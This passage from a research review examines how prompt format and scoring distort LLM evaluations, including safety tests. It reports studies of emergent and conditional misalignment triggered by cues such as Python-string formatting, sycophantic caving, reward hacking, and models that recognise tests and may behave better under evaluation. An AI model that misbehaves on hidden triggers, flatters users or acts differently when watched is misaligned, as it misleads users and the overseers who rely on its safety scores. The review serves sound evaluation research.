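*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual reading of these results, arguing that models mostly give the same answers whatever the template and that crude scoring makes the answers look different. An extraction program that searches for "B" may mark "The second option" wrong. Ranking the option letters by probability can also fail, because a model about to write a sentence may assign little probability to any of them.

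They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Where they could, they scored the replies twice, once by the conventional method and once with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, where the conventional method was probability ranking, it gave Gemma 2 9B accuracies from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

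Model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates, where 1 means every template produced the same order.

| Benchmark | Probability ranking | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The conventional scoring program for MATH, a set of competition problems, already recognises equivalent ways of writing a formula. The correlation across all seven models on MATH was 0.96 with either method, which supports the view that good scoring removes much of the problem.

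In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on seven tasks, using five templates that asked for the answer in different forms and five random seeds for each. The average spread in scores was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4. When the template asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in code-block markers, so the extraction program could read only 2.8% of its replies and counted the rest as wrong. Running five seeds did not correct this, because Phi-4 formatted its answers the same way under most of them.

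Scoring explains only part of the effect. Even with a judge, the rankings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, correlated at only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on just 52% of the GPQA questions. Run-to-run noise of the kind *RCCM* measured may account for some of the inconsistency. Still, a model can change many of its answers while its total score hardly changes, and this would affect a study of which questions it gets wrong.

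The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. GPT-4o wrote the 12 templates as paraphrases, so the wording varied along with the layout. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers changed both the grading method and what was graded, since probability ranking uses the model's probabilities and the judge reads its written reply. Seleznyov and colleagues, who included two worked examples in each prompt, found probability ranking more stable than exact matching of written answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with probability ranking and 16 with exact matching. Sclar and colleagues likewise found larger median spreads, of 12 to 28 points, when they matched written answers. So probability ranking is not always unstable, and the 28-point deviation in *Flaw or Artifact?* may depend on the templates used there.

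Replacing the scoring program with a judge can also introduce errors, because judges have their own biases, for example towards longer answers. The judge in this study had an easy task, because it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. On ARC-Challenge, a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same accuracies. A judge that has to decide whether a reply is sycophantic or evasive usually has no answer key, so its agreement with people on science questions is weak evidence that it will be reliable on such tasks.

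### Scoring faults that survive repetition

Even if Hua and colleagues are entirely right and layout does not affect how well models answer, the reported scores are still wrong, and a rerun would repeat the error. The dispute affects only the remedy, which is a better grader if the scoring is at fault and more prompt templates if the models are sensitive to layout.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured a fault of this kind. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and some report that the trained models also do better on tests of general knowledge. Lyu ran four such models of about 7 billion parameters, and the base models they came from, on three multiple-choice tests. With answers extracted by programs from public code, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their base models. The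 gain shrank to 4.0 points when Lyu rescored the same stored answers with a program that accepts any clearly stated answer.

The remaining 82% of the gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. Mathematics training had taught them to put the final answer inside a box, a typesetting command that several extraction programs look for. Among the answers that Lyu's program could read, 58% from the trained models contained a box, compared with 27% from the base models, which mostly wrote something like "The answer is B". When language models read the answers in place of Lyu's program, the estimated share of the gain due to format was 77%. When the prompt asked for a box, 79% of the gain still came from format.

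This is a real case of the confound in the sycophancy example, where training teaches a model the layout of the test. It doesn't affect every model, because Lyu found almost no such effect in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe. It also doesn't show that published gains are inflated by the same amount, because Lyu chose the combinations of extraction programs and tests. But when those programs were applied to identical text, the largest and smallest reported gains for the same pair of models, test and prompt differed by a median of 15 points.

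Controlling the format has sometimes overturned a finding. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a method that chooses which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. Under the original set-up, they found that the method's gain came only from repairing badly formatted answers, and that using one fixed arrangement of layers for all questions did better. They then switched to a prompt that already produced correctly formatted answers, and also used more data and their own search procedure. With these changes, the method's first choice on every model was to run the layers in their ordinary order, which left no gain.

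*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its main negative result reversed when the prompt format changed. All 12 of its fine-tuned models showed a deficit on commonsense questions, which the paper puts at 3.0 points. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it appears, because all 12 had answered by reasoning at length. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that called for a single letter, the deficit became an advantage of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. They could not use the shorter format everywhere, because on logic questions it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

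## Question format in measurements of safety, values and misalignment

Safety scores can depend heavily on a test's *question format*, which is whether the test asks for a choice or for free text. Many safety benchmarks ask a model to pick a lettered option, whereas people mostly write to models and read their replies. When a new layout changes a model's score on a test of ability, the change is clearly a nuisance, because the right answers are the same. Changes in safety and values scores are harder to interpret, because a model might really behave differently when the same question comes in another form.

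### Multiple choice and free text

*Safety Under Scaffolding* originally set out to test whether scaffolds change how safe a model appears. Its author publicly registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical analysis before collecting data. Six leading models of February 2026 answered 2,617 items on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, both directly and through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

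Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce has the model split a task into sub-questions, answer them in separate calls and then combine the answers. A trace of these calls suggested that the score fell because answer options were lost along the way. The options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but almost never in the inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions, so those calls were in effect answering free-text questions. In a test on 200 items, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4 Maverick.

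Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it does not protect against this kind of error, because the question format is fixed whether or not it is registered.

A separate experiment compared the two question formats. Its design was fixed before data collection but was not part of the original registration. Five models answered 220 matched items in each format, both directly and through a scaffold that kept the whole question visible, giving 4,400 answers.

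| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy (70 items) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Social bias (60 items) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness (30 items) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (10 items) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (50 items) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Higher scores are better on every row. The seemingly small gap on social bias reflects a drop in unsafe answers from 34 to 5 out of 600. A developer who reported only the free-text result would have shown about a seventh as many failures.

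On sycophancy, the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, so it would not cancel in a comparison of the two. On the same 70 items, GPT-5.2 led by 15 points in multiple choice and trailed by 15 in free text. This smaller experiment shows that changing the procedure helped Opus 4.6 far more than GPT-5.2. The reversal in their order is weaker evidence than it seems, because Opus 4.6 led by 49.0% to 42.5% in the main study, which had about 500 multiple-choice items on sycophancy. The order of the two models in multiple choice therefore seems to depend on which items they answer.

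### A gap with two possible causes

The two formats were also scored differently, which confounds the comparison. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice replies, while a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the free-text replies with a separate rubric for each test. Models may give in to the user less often when no flattering option is shown, or the judge may grade some replies as independent when they lean towards the user. Either would raise the free-text score, so the 19.6-point difference can't be attributed to the question format alone.

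The study's checks narrow the possibilities only slightly. Free-text answers scored lower than multiple choice on general knowledge, so the judge was not lenient on every task, but it could still have been lenient under the sycophancy rubric. The questions on facts about AI were meant as a neutral comparison, but there were only ten, and the confidence interval for the gap between formats runs from −16 to +15 points. A language model audited the verdicts on 30 free-text answers about social bias and found none that were lenient. A stronger check would be for people to match each free-text reply on sycophancy to the nearest of the original options, without knowing which model wrote it. This would put both formats on the same scale.

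The main study shows how much the scoring method can matter when the replies stay the same. One of its tests checks whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. An earlier version of the study classified these replies by searching for typical refusal phrases, although the registered plan specified a judge. On 11,622 replies, Cohen's kappa between the keyword classifier and the judge was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

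The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. An apparent drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 points under the judge's scoring. Switching to the judge also lowered the estimated rate at which scaffolds leaked information between calls from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only a reduction in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce was about the same, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on about 95% of a sample, which makes the first judge's results more credible, though both judges could be making the same mistakes.

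Multiple choice can also miss the behaviour of interest. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Whether a model picked the right answer to a question did not predict whether it would refuse the same question in free text.

### Questions about values and beliefs

Researchers also give models opinion surveys and treat the answers as evidence of political leanings or moral values. These questions have no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent. Kamal and colleagues made the same prompt changes to factual questions and to questions from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. Averaged over all the changes, models gave their most common answer on 84.9% of prompt variants for factual questions and 78.7% for questions about values and beliefs.

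| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Values and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Separators, spacing and letter case | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Replacing words with near-synonyms affected the two kinds of question almost equally. Changing separators, spacing and letter case, which carry no meaning, produced a 13-point gap between the two kinds. If the answers expressed settled views, one would expect them to change no more with spacing than with vocabulary.

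Part of the drop to 0.485 in the top row may come from how the study matched reordered options to the originals. A model's share of correct answers cannot exceed the share of its most common answer, so this figure would mean that the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right once the options were reordered. Open models usually do much better than that on such tests. The measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree", so it does not show how often a model changed sides.

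Even with these reservations, the results undermine any claim about a model's values that rests on one prompt. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer should not count as a stable belief unless it persists when the prompt changes. Adding up answers to many questions, as political tests do, helps only if the prompt shifts those answers in different directions. Suppose a layout makes a model more likely to pick the first option, and the first option is always "strongly agree". Every answer then shifts toward agreement, which gives the total a political slant.

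People's survey answers also depend on wording and order, and few would conclude that people have no values. Sensitivity to format is therefore weak grounds for saying that models have no stable tendencies at all. The same comparison is a reason to vary wording and order in surveys of models too, so it doesn't justify relying on a single prompt. The study covers only forced choices, so it leaves open how steady a model's opinions are when it can explain itself, qualify its answer or decline to give one.

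### When misbehaviour depends on the prompt

In the cases so far, a careful team could treat the effect of format as unwanted variation and average over several formats. With *emergent misalignment*, averaging could hide a real danger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small, specialised dataset. The behaviour must appear on prompts and in content outside the subject of that training, and it must not simply reflect a loss of ability. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

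In the usual test, the fine-tuned model answers a handful of open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a judge scores the answers. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that the measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the response format, the choice of questions, the judge and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Some of the dependence on prompts comes from the models themselves, so it doesn't by itself show that much of the phenomenon is an artifact.

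Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and zero when the user was bored on a road trip.

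The effects were larger with insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, with and without a cue that resembles the training data.

| Model and training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Same | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
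| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour needs both the training and the cue, so it is an interaction in the model's behaviour. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when told to format them as Python strings, and versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the classroom cue. The evidence is weaker in some rows. The 0.41% is a small residue from two of the eight questions, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3% with the classroom cue.

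If a team tested the model in the first row with ten templates, only one of which asked for a Python string, the average rate of misaligned answers would be below 2.6% and the median below 0.4%. Either figure would make the model look nearly harmless, although it gives misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time in a format that programmers might well request. The spread between the highest and lowest rates would reveal the problem, but only if the team had included the Python template.

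Guessing the right template can be difficult. Inoculation prompting, a countermeasure to emergent misalignment, adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to training examples that taught GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona whenever a prompt asked for a particular answer layout. In nine of ten training runs, the models then almost never called themselves Hitler unless a system prompt was present, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the instruction.

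With the training instruction back in the prompt, the rate in those nine models was close to 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back in many answers. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random training seed. Retraining with new seeds would therefore reveal this variation, while retesting one model could not.

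Most of these experiments trained models differently from how companies train their leading models. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong trivia answers, the original training instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. Two other system prompts, one similar in form and one opposite in meaning, no longer triggered it. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning and 18.4% when it did not. The danger may therefore be smaller in commercial models, but misalignment persisted in both tests.

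### What the prompt asks and how it looks

When an effect appears under one prompt and not another, it could depend on the prompt's meaning or only on its layout. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Without any fine-tuning, they put eight pieces of harmful advice in Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, followed by a space for the next answer. In the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents to consult.

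The first framing produced 30.0 percentage points more misaligned answers than the second when the advice was about finance, and 31.6 points more when it was about extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice tested, and it remained on a subset of 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or similar subjects. People who graded a sample without knowing the condition also found the gap.

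They then tested a new set of questions with both framings written in four layouts: Markdown, XML, lines of structured data and a transcript. The gap was between 51 and 68 points in all eight combinations of layout and subject. The question-and-answer layout alone did not raise the rate, which stayed at zero when labels presented the same pairs as bad examples or as cases involving other people. But adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%.

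A crossed experiment paired harmful and safe documents of equal length with both kinds of instruction. Harmful text with an instruction to continue it produced 54.3% misaligned answers on each subject, while the other three combinations produced at most 1.4%. The instruction alone was therefore not responsible either.

These results make a layout artifact very unlikely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply be following an instruction to continue a harmful pattern, as they would follow other instructions. The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. A team that tested only the last three would correctly report no effect in them, but would be wrong to conclude that the original finding was false.

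The format of the training data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training sets in a different format and tried to preserve their content. Bad medical advice, for example, became Python functions that returned the same advice. The change reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Turning a conversation into a function also alters its wording and length, so the content was preserved less closely than in Sclar and colleagues' experiments with colons and spaces.

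Li and colleagues also found a way to predict which prompts would bring out the misbehaviour. Before the harmful training, they ran 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena through each model and measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the training data. After training, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the untrained models. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for single prompts. Even so, it would be surprising if a pattern predicted by a measurement from before training were only noise from the test.

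Some of the variation has no such sensible interpretation. When Li and colleagues added random text fragments to the end of the eight standard questions, the average harmfulness score for a question varied across a range of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Part of this range is chance, because they sampled only 30 answers for each of 200 fragments. If single answers had a standard deviation of 35 points, noise alone would typically produce a range of about 35 points. The remainder suggests that the score under one exact wording is a poor guide to the score under another.

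### One stated context or a general disposition?

Reading the stored replies is a good way to begin sorting these cases. If a new format changes the score but not the meaning of the replies, as happened when an extraction program could not read Phi-4's code blocks, the effect is an artifact of the scoring. If the replies differ in meaning, the model has behaved differently. Whether that undermines a finding depends on whether the researchers claim that the model behaves a certain way in one stated context or that it is disposed to behave that way across contexts.

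Some claims describe a model's behavior in one context, such as "After this training, GPT-4o gives misaligned answers about 22% of the time when told to format them as Python strings." A low rate under other prompts is not evidence against that claim. "Claude Opus 4.6 is sycophantic" is a claim about a disposition, which covers many situations that no one has tested. Neither a score from lettered options nor a score from free text is enough to establish it alone. Claims that a model is safe are even harder to establish, because a single context in which it misbehaves refutes them.

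| Claim | What a replication should vary | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves in one stated context | Details that the description leaves open, such as spacing, exact wording and the judge | The rate in that context, next to the rate for a control model |
| The model has a disposition across contexts | Those details, and also the contexts, drawn from the range that the claim covers | The average and the spread between contexts |
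| The model does not misbehave | The same, with contexts that resemble the training data | The highest rate found and a list of the contexts tried |

Averaging over random fragments of text is right because nobody needs to know how a model behaves after one particular meaningless fragment. But people do ask these models for code, so the rate for Python strings should be reported separately rather than averaged in. The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce likewise affects anyone who deploys that scaffold, although it is poor evidence that the models' values changed.

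The distinction could become an excuse, because researchers whose finding fails under a new template can always reply that it holds only in the original context. Earp and Trafimow describe a similar problem in psychology, where defenders of an effect can blame a new method. To make the reply testable, researchers should name the feature of the context that matters, write new prompts with and without it, and give both sets to the trained model and to a control. The fish-recipe result largely meets this standard, because the researchers chose the feature when they designed the training data and wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the sea.

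For 12 of their 13 harmful training sets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning on the same subject could explain the increase in the models trained on harmful answers. Using the model before fine-tuning as the control would have ruled out only the test prompts.

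Researchers can also agree about how a model behaves but disagree about whether the behaviour counts as emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues want to measure misbehaviour that has spread beyond the subject of the training data, so they remove test items on that subject, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code. For a model trained on poisonous fish recipes, a strict version of this rule might exclude questions about fishing trips, which are the questions on which that model misbehaved. Removing such items makes sense when measuring how far misbehaviour spreads, but a test meant to show that a model is safe should keep them.

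Testing for these cues is easier for evaluators who know what the model was trained on. Outside evaluators often do not, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that searching through all possible triggers is practical. They describe work from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment in chat tests to zero, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

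## Two alignment findings re-tested with the format controlled

Researchers can expose a confound between two features by adding a condition in which only one of them changes. In 2026, researchers used such conditions to re-test two alignment findings. The first was that language models give in to users more often when the objection comes before the model's answer. The second was that a model's internal activity shows whether it has recognised a test.

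### Objections before and after the answer

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's objection made ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro switch between right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and medical questions. The objections had four strengths. The weakest expressed only doubt, and the stronger ones added, in turn, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. Each objection either followed the model's answer in the same conversation or appeared with the question in a new conversation, before the model had answered.

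On the mathematics problems, the models were sycophantic 61.75% of the time when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% of the time when it came after. On the medical questions there was no significant difference. Fanous and colleagues attributed the gap to timing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites this finding as a sign that sycophancy is more common when users state their beliefs at the outset. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses the same protocol, delivering every objection both before and after the answer.

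In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) compared the two templates and found a second difference. At the two weakest levels of objection, only the "before" template names an answer for the model to adopt. The table paraphrases the weakest objection and the condition they added.

| Condition | What the user writes | Timing | Names an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original "after" | You are wrong, are you sure? Give just the correct answer. | After | No |
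| Original "before" | Why is X the answer to this question? Give just the correct answer. | Before | Yes |
| Added by Gupta and colleagues | The answer is X. You are wrong, are you sure? Give just the correct answer. | After | Yes |

The difference is hard to avoid, because when an objection comes before any answer, there is no answer to reject, so the objection has to propose one. At the two stronger levels, the invented justification mentions the proposed answer in both templates.

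Gupta and colleagues measured the *follow rate*, the share of replies that match the answer the user asserts. The original comparison then splits exactly into two parts:

before − after = (after, named − after) + (before − after, named)

The first bracket changes only whether the user names an answer, and the second is meant to change only the timing. The tests used three small open models, with 20 replies per item. The figures are in percentage points.

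| Model and test | Original comparison | Naming alone | Timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The original comparison is positive in all five rows, which would suggest each time that early objections are more persuasive. But the effect of timing is negative in three of them.

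The free-text rows average over all four strengths, so the effect can also be checked at each strength separately. If naming an answer is responsible, the effect should disappear wherever both original templates already name one. For Llama, the effect was 49.5 points with plain doubt and 47.5 with a claim of expertise, but 5.9 with a justification and 4.3 with a citation. The last two figures are not significant, but they are based on too few items to rule out a small remaining effect.

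Gupta and colleagues also report a rerun that repeated a confounded result. They ran Qwen3-4B on the multiple-choice test twice, with fresh random draws. The original comparison gave a gap of 34.4 points the first time and 34.6 the second, and naming accounted for about 14 of those points in both runs. They did not rerun the three conditions in which the effect of timing reversed. But the 12.4-point gap for Llama in free text was so far from zero (p ≈ 0.000005) that a rerun of the same size would almost certainly have reproduced it, with the wrong sign for the effect of timing.

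### What the follow rate leaves out

The follow rate probably overstates how much naming an answer increases caving. In the original "after" condition the user asserts no answer, so presumably a reply counted only if it happened to match the answer named in the other conditions. If that answer is B, the follow rate doesn't count a model that caves by switching from A to C. The follow rate also combines giving up a right answer with accepting a correct suggestion, which users usually want.

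Gupta and colleagues report the two separately for the multiple-choice tests. This is how often each model gave up an answer that it had originally got right:

| Model | After, no answer named | After, answer named | Before, answer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

By this measure, naming an answer adds 25 to 30 points for the first two models, rather than 46 to 49, and both still cave less when the objection comes first. Llama now does so even in the original comparison (22.7% against 29.3%). Qwen3-4B is still an exception, but a weaker one. It seldom gave up a right answer in any condition, and its positive timing effect comes mostly from accepting correct suggestions, which it did 79.9% of the time when they came first and 42.4% when they came afterwards.

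Sinha's *SycoBench-600* avoids both problems. It tests doubt, authority and a named wrong answer as separate conditions, and it measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions and resists incorrect ones.

### How far the correction reaches

The result from Gupta and colleagues means that the original design can't support a conclusion about timing for any model. It doesn't show that the published gap of 5.23 points was due to naming, and they don't claim to break that number down. Fanous and colleagues tested proprietary models, whereas the largest model in the re-test has 8 billion parameters. The published figure also pools all four strengths, and the templates differ in naming at only two of them.

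Gupta and colleagues' own comparison doesn't fully isolate timing either, because the wording changes too. The "before" template asks why the answer is X, while the added condition tells the model that it is wrong. In the free-text test, the "before" template instead mentions a claim that the answer is X and that any other answer is incorrect. They describe both versions as SycEval's own. Llama's timing effect was negative with both wordings, so it is unlikely to depend on one phrase.

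A second language model wrote the free-text objections and graded the replies. On a sample of 35 replies, its grades agreed with the majority of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. However, the objections were tailored to each model's first answer, so the two models in the free-text test did not face identical pressure.

Some evidence from larger models also suggests that later objections are more persuasive. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a competing answer to a question they had already answered. The models accepted it more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when the models saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. Both conditions name the competing answer, so naming it can't explain the difference. But comparing two answers as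 a judge is a different task from answering a user who objects in advance, so this supports the reversal only indirectly.

### The place of the answer-format instruction

Every objection in SycEval includes an instruction to give just the correct answer, concisely. Benchmark designers add instructions like this to make replies easy to grade, and they rarely treat the choice of message as part of the experiment. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the objection to the original question.

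In multiple choice, where the instruction was to reply with a single letter, the move raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. Both models were tested on the same 36 questions, which both had answered correctly, and with the same invented arguments against their answers. The 26.8-point difference between the two shifts is significant on its own (p = 0.006) and after correction for the study's six main tests, but not after correction for all 41 comparisons. The two versions of the instruction also differed slightly in wording.

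The free-text test removed the difference in wording by moving the same sentence unchanged. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points. Qwen3-4B's changed by 0.7, and an equivalence test put any real change within 4.5 points. The template's effect therefore depends on the model, which changes the gap between the two models. With the instruction in the objection, Llama gave up a right answer 54.7% of the time and Qwen3-4B 32.8%, a gap of 22 points. With the instruction in the question, the rates were 42.8% and 28.8%, a gap of 14 points.

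The length of the replies suggests one reason. In multiple choice, Llama's median reply to the objection was a single character when the format instruction was part of the objection. When the instruction was in the question, the median was 284 characters, and the replies discussed the argument before settling on an answer. Llama caved 80.1% of the time with the instruction in the objection and 73.2% with it in the question, although that difference could be chance. With no format instruction, the rate was 59.5%. An instruction meant only to simplify grading may therefore also keep the model from reasoning about whether the user is right.

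### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make its safety scores misleading. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so some researchers instead examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. A *linear probe* is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. If a probe can separate tests from ordinary requests, researchers usually infer that the model represents the difference.

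Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used only prompt length or only the number of special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had not simply exploited superficial features. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) then applied the same data and method to models of many sizes and reported that evaluation awareness grows predictably with scale.

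In the original study, Nguyen and colleagues had already noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests tended to have more structure, and that it classified real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark items. The two baselines, length and special characters, capture only part of what makes a prompt look like a benchmark question, so a probe that had learned the rest, such as the layout of a question with its options, would still beat them.

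In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four groups of prompts to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the first two groups in the table, which is the usual comparison. A second probe was trained on all four, so that format no longer predicted purpose. The last two columns give the share of prompts each probe labelled as evaluation.

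| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in casual format | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Tests in casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | 0.0% | 100.0% |

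The standard probe classified prompts by their format in every group. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths in the first two groups. Tone does not explain it either, because rewriting user requests in formal academic language, without changing their structure, left the share labelled as evaluation near zero.

A rerun would have used only the first two groups, where every test looks like a benchmark and every user request looks like a chat. A probe that detected layout would get the same near-perfect score on those groups as one that detected purpose.

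### What the probe result does and does not overturn

Devbunova studied one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and built the standard probe for the study rather than re-testing a published one. This matters because Nguyen and colleagues trained their preferred probe on pairs that contained the same question in the same layout and differed only in whether the answer was yes or no. The probe therefore couldn't have learned to rely on layout from any difference within a pair. Layout is still a confound when researchers check such a probe by comparing benchmarks with real chats.

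Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also trained probes on matched pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe from the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. But the test prompts again came from a benchmark and from real chats, so format could account for some of that success.

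The substitute datasets raise a harder problem, because the probe can be wrong about where a prompt came from and still be right about the model's state. An opening line from a MuTual dialogue contains little that would show even a careful reader that it comes from a test, so a probe that labels it as ordinary conversation may be correct about the model's state. A user's request rewritten as a question with four lettered options does look like a test, and if the model treats it as one, the probe is right to label it that way. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe's output depends on format, but not whether the model's own recognition of tests does too.

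Some evidence suggests that it does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a range of open models classify the prompts in Devbunova's four groups. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 0.68 and 0.64 on ordinary transcripts, fell to 0.51 and 0.49 because they labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format as a test, whatever its origin.

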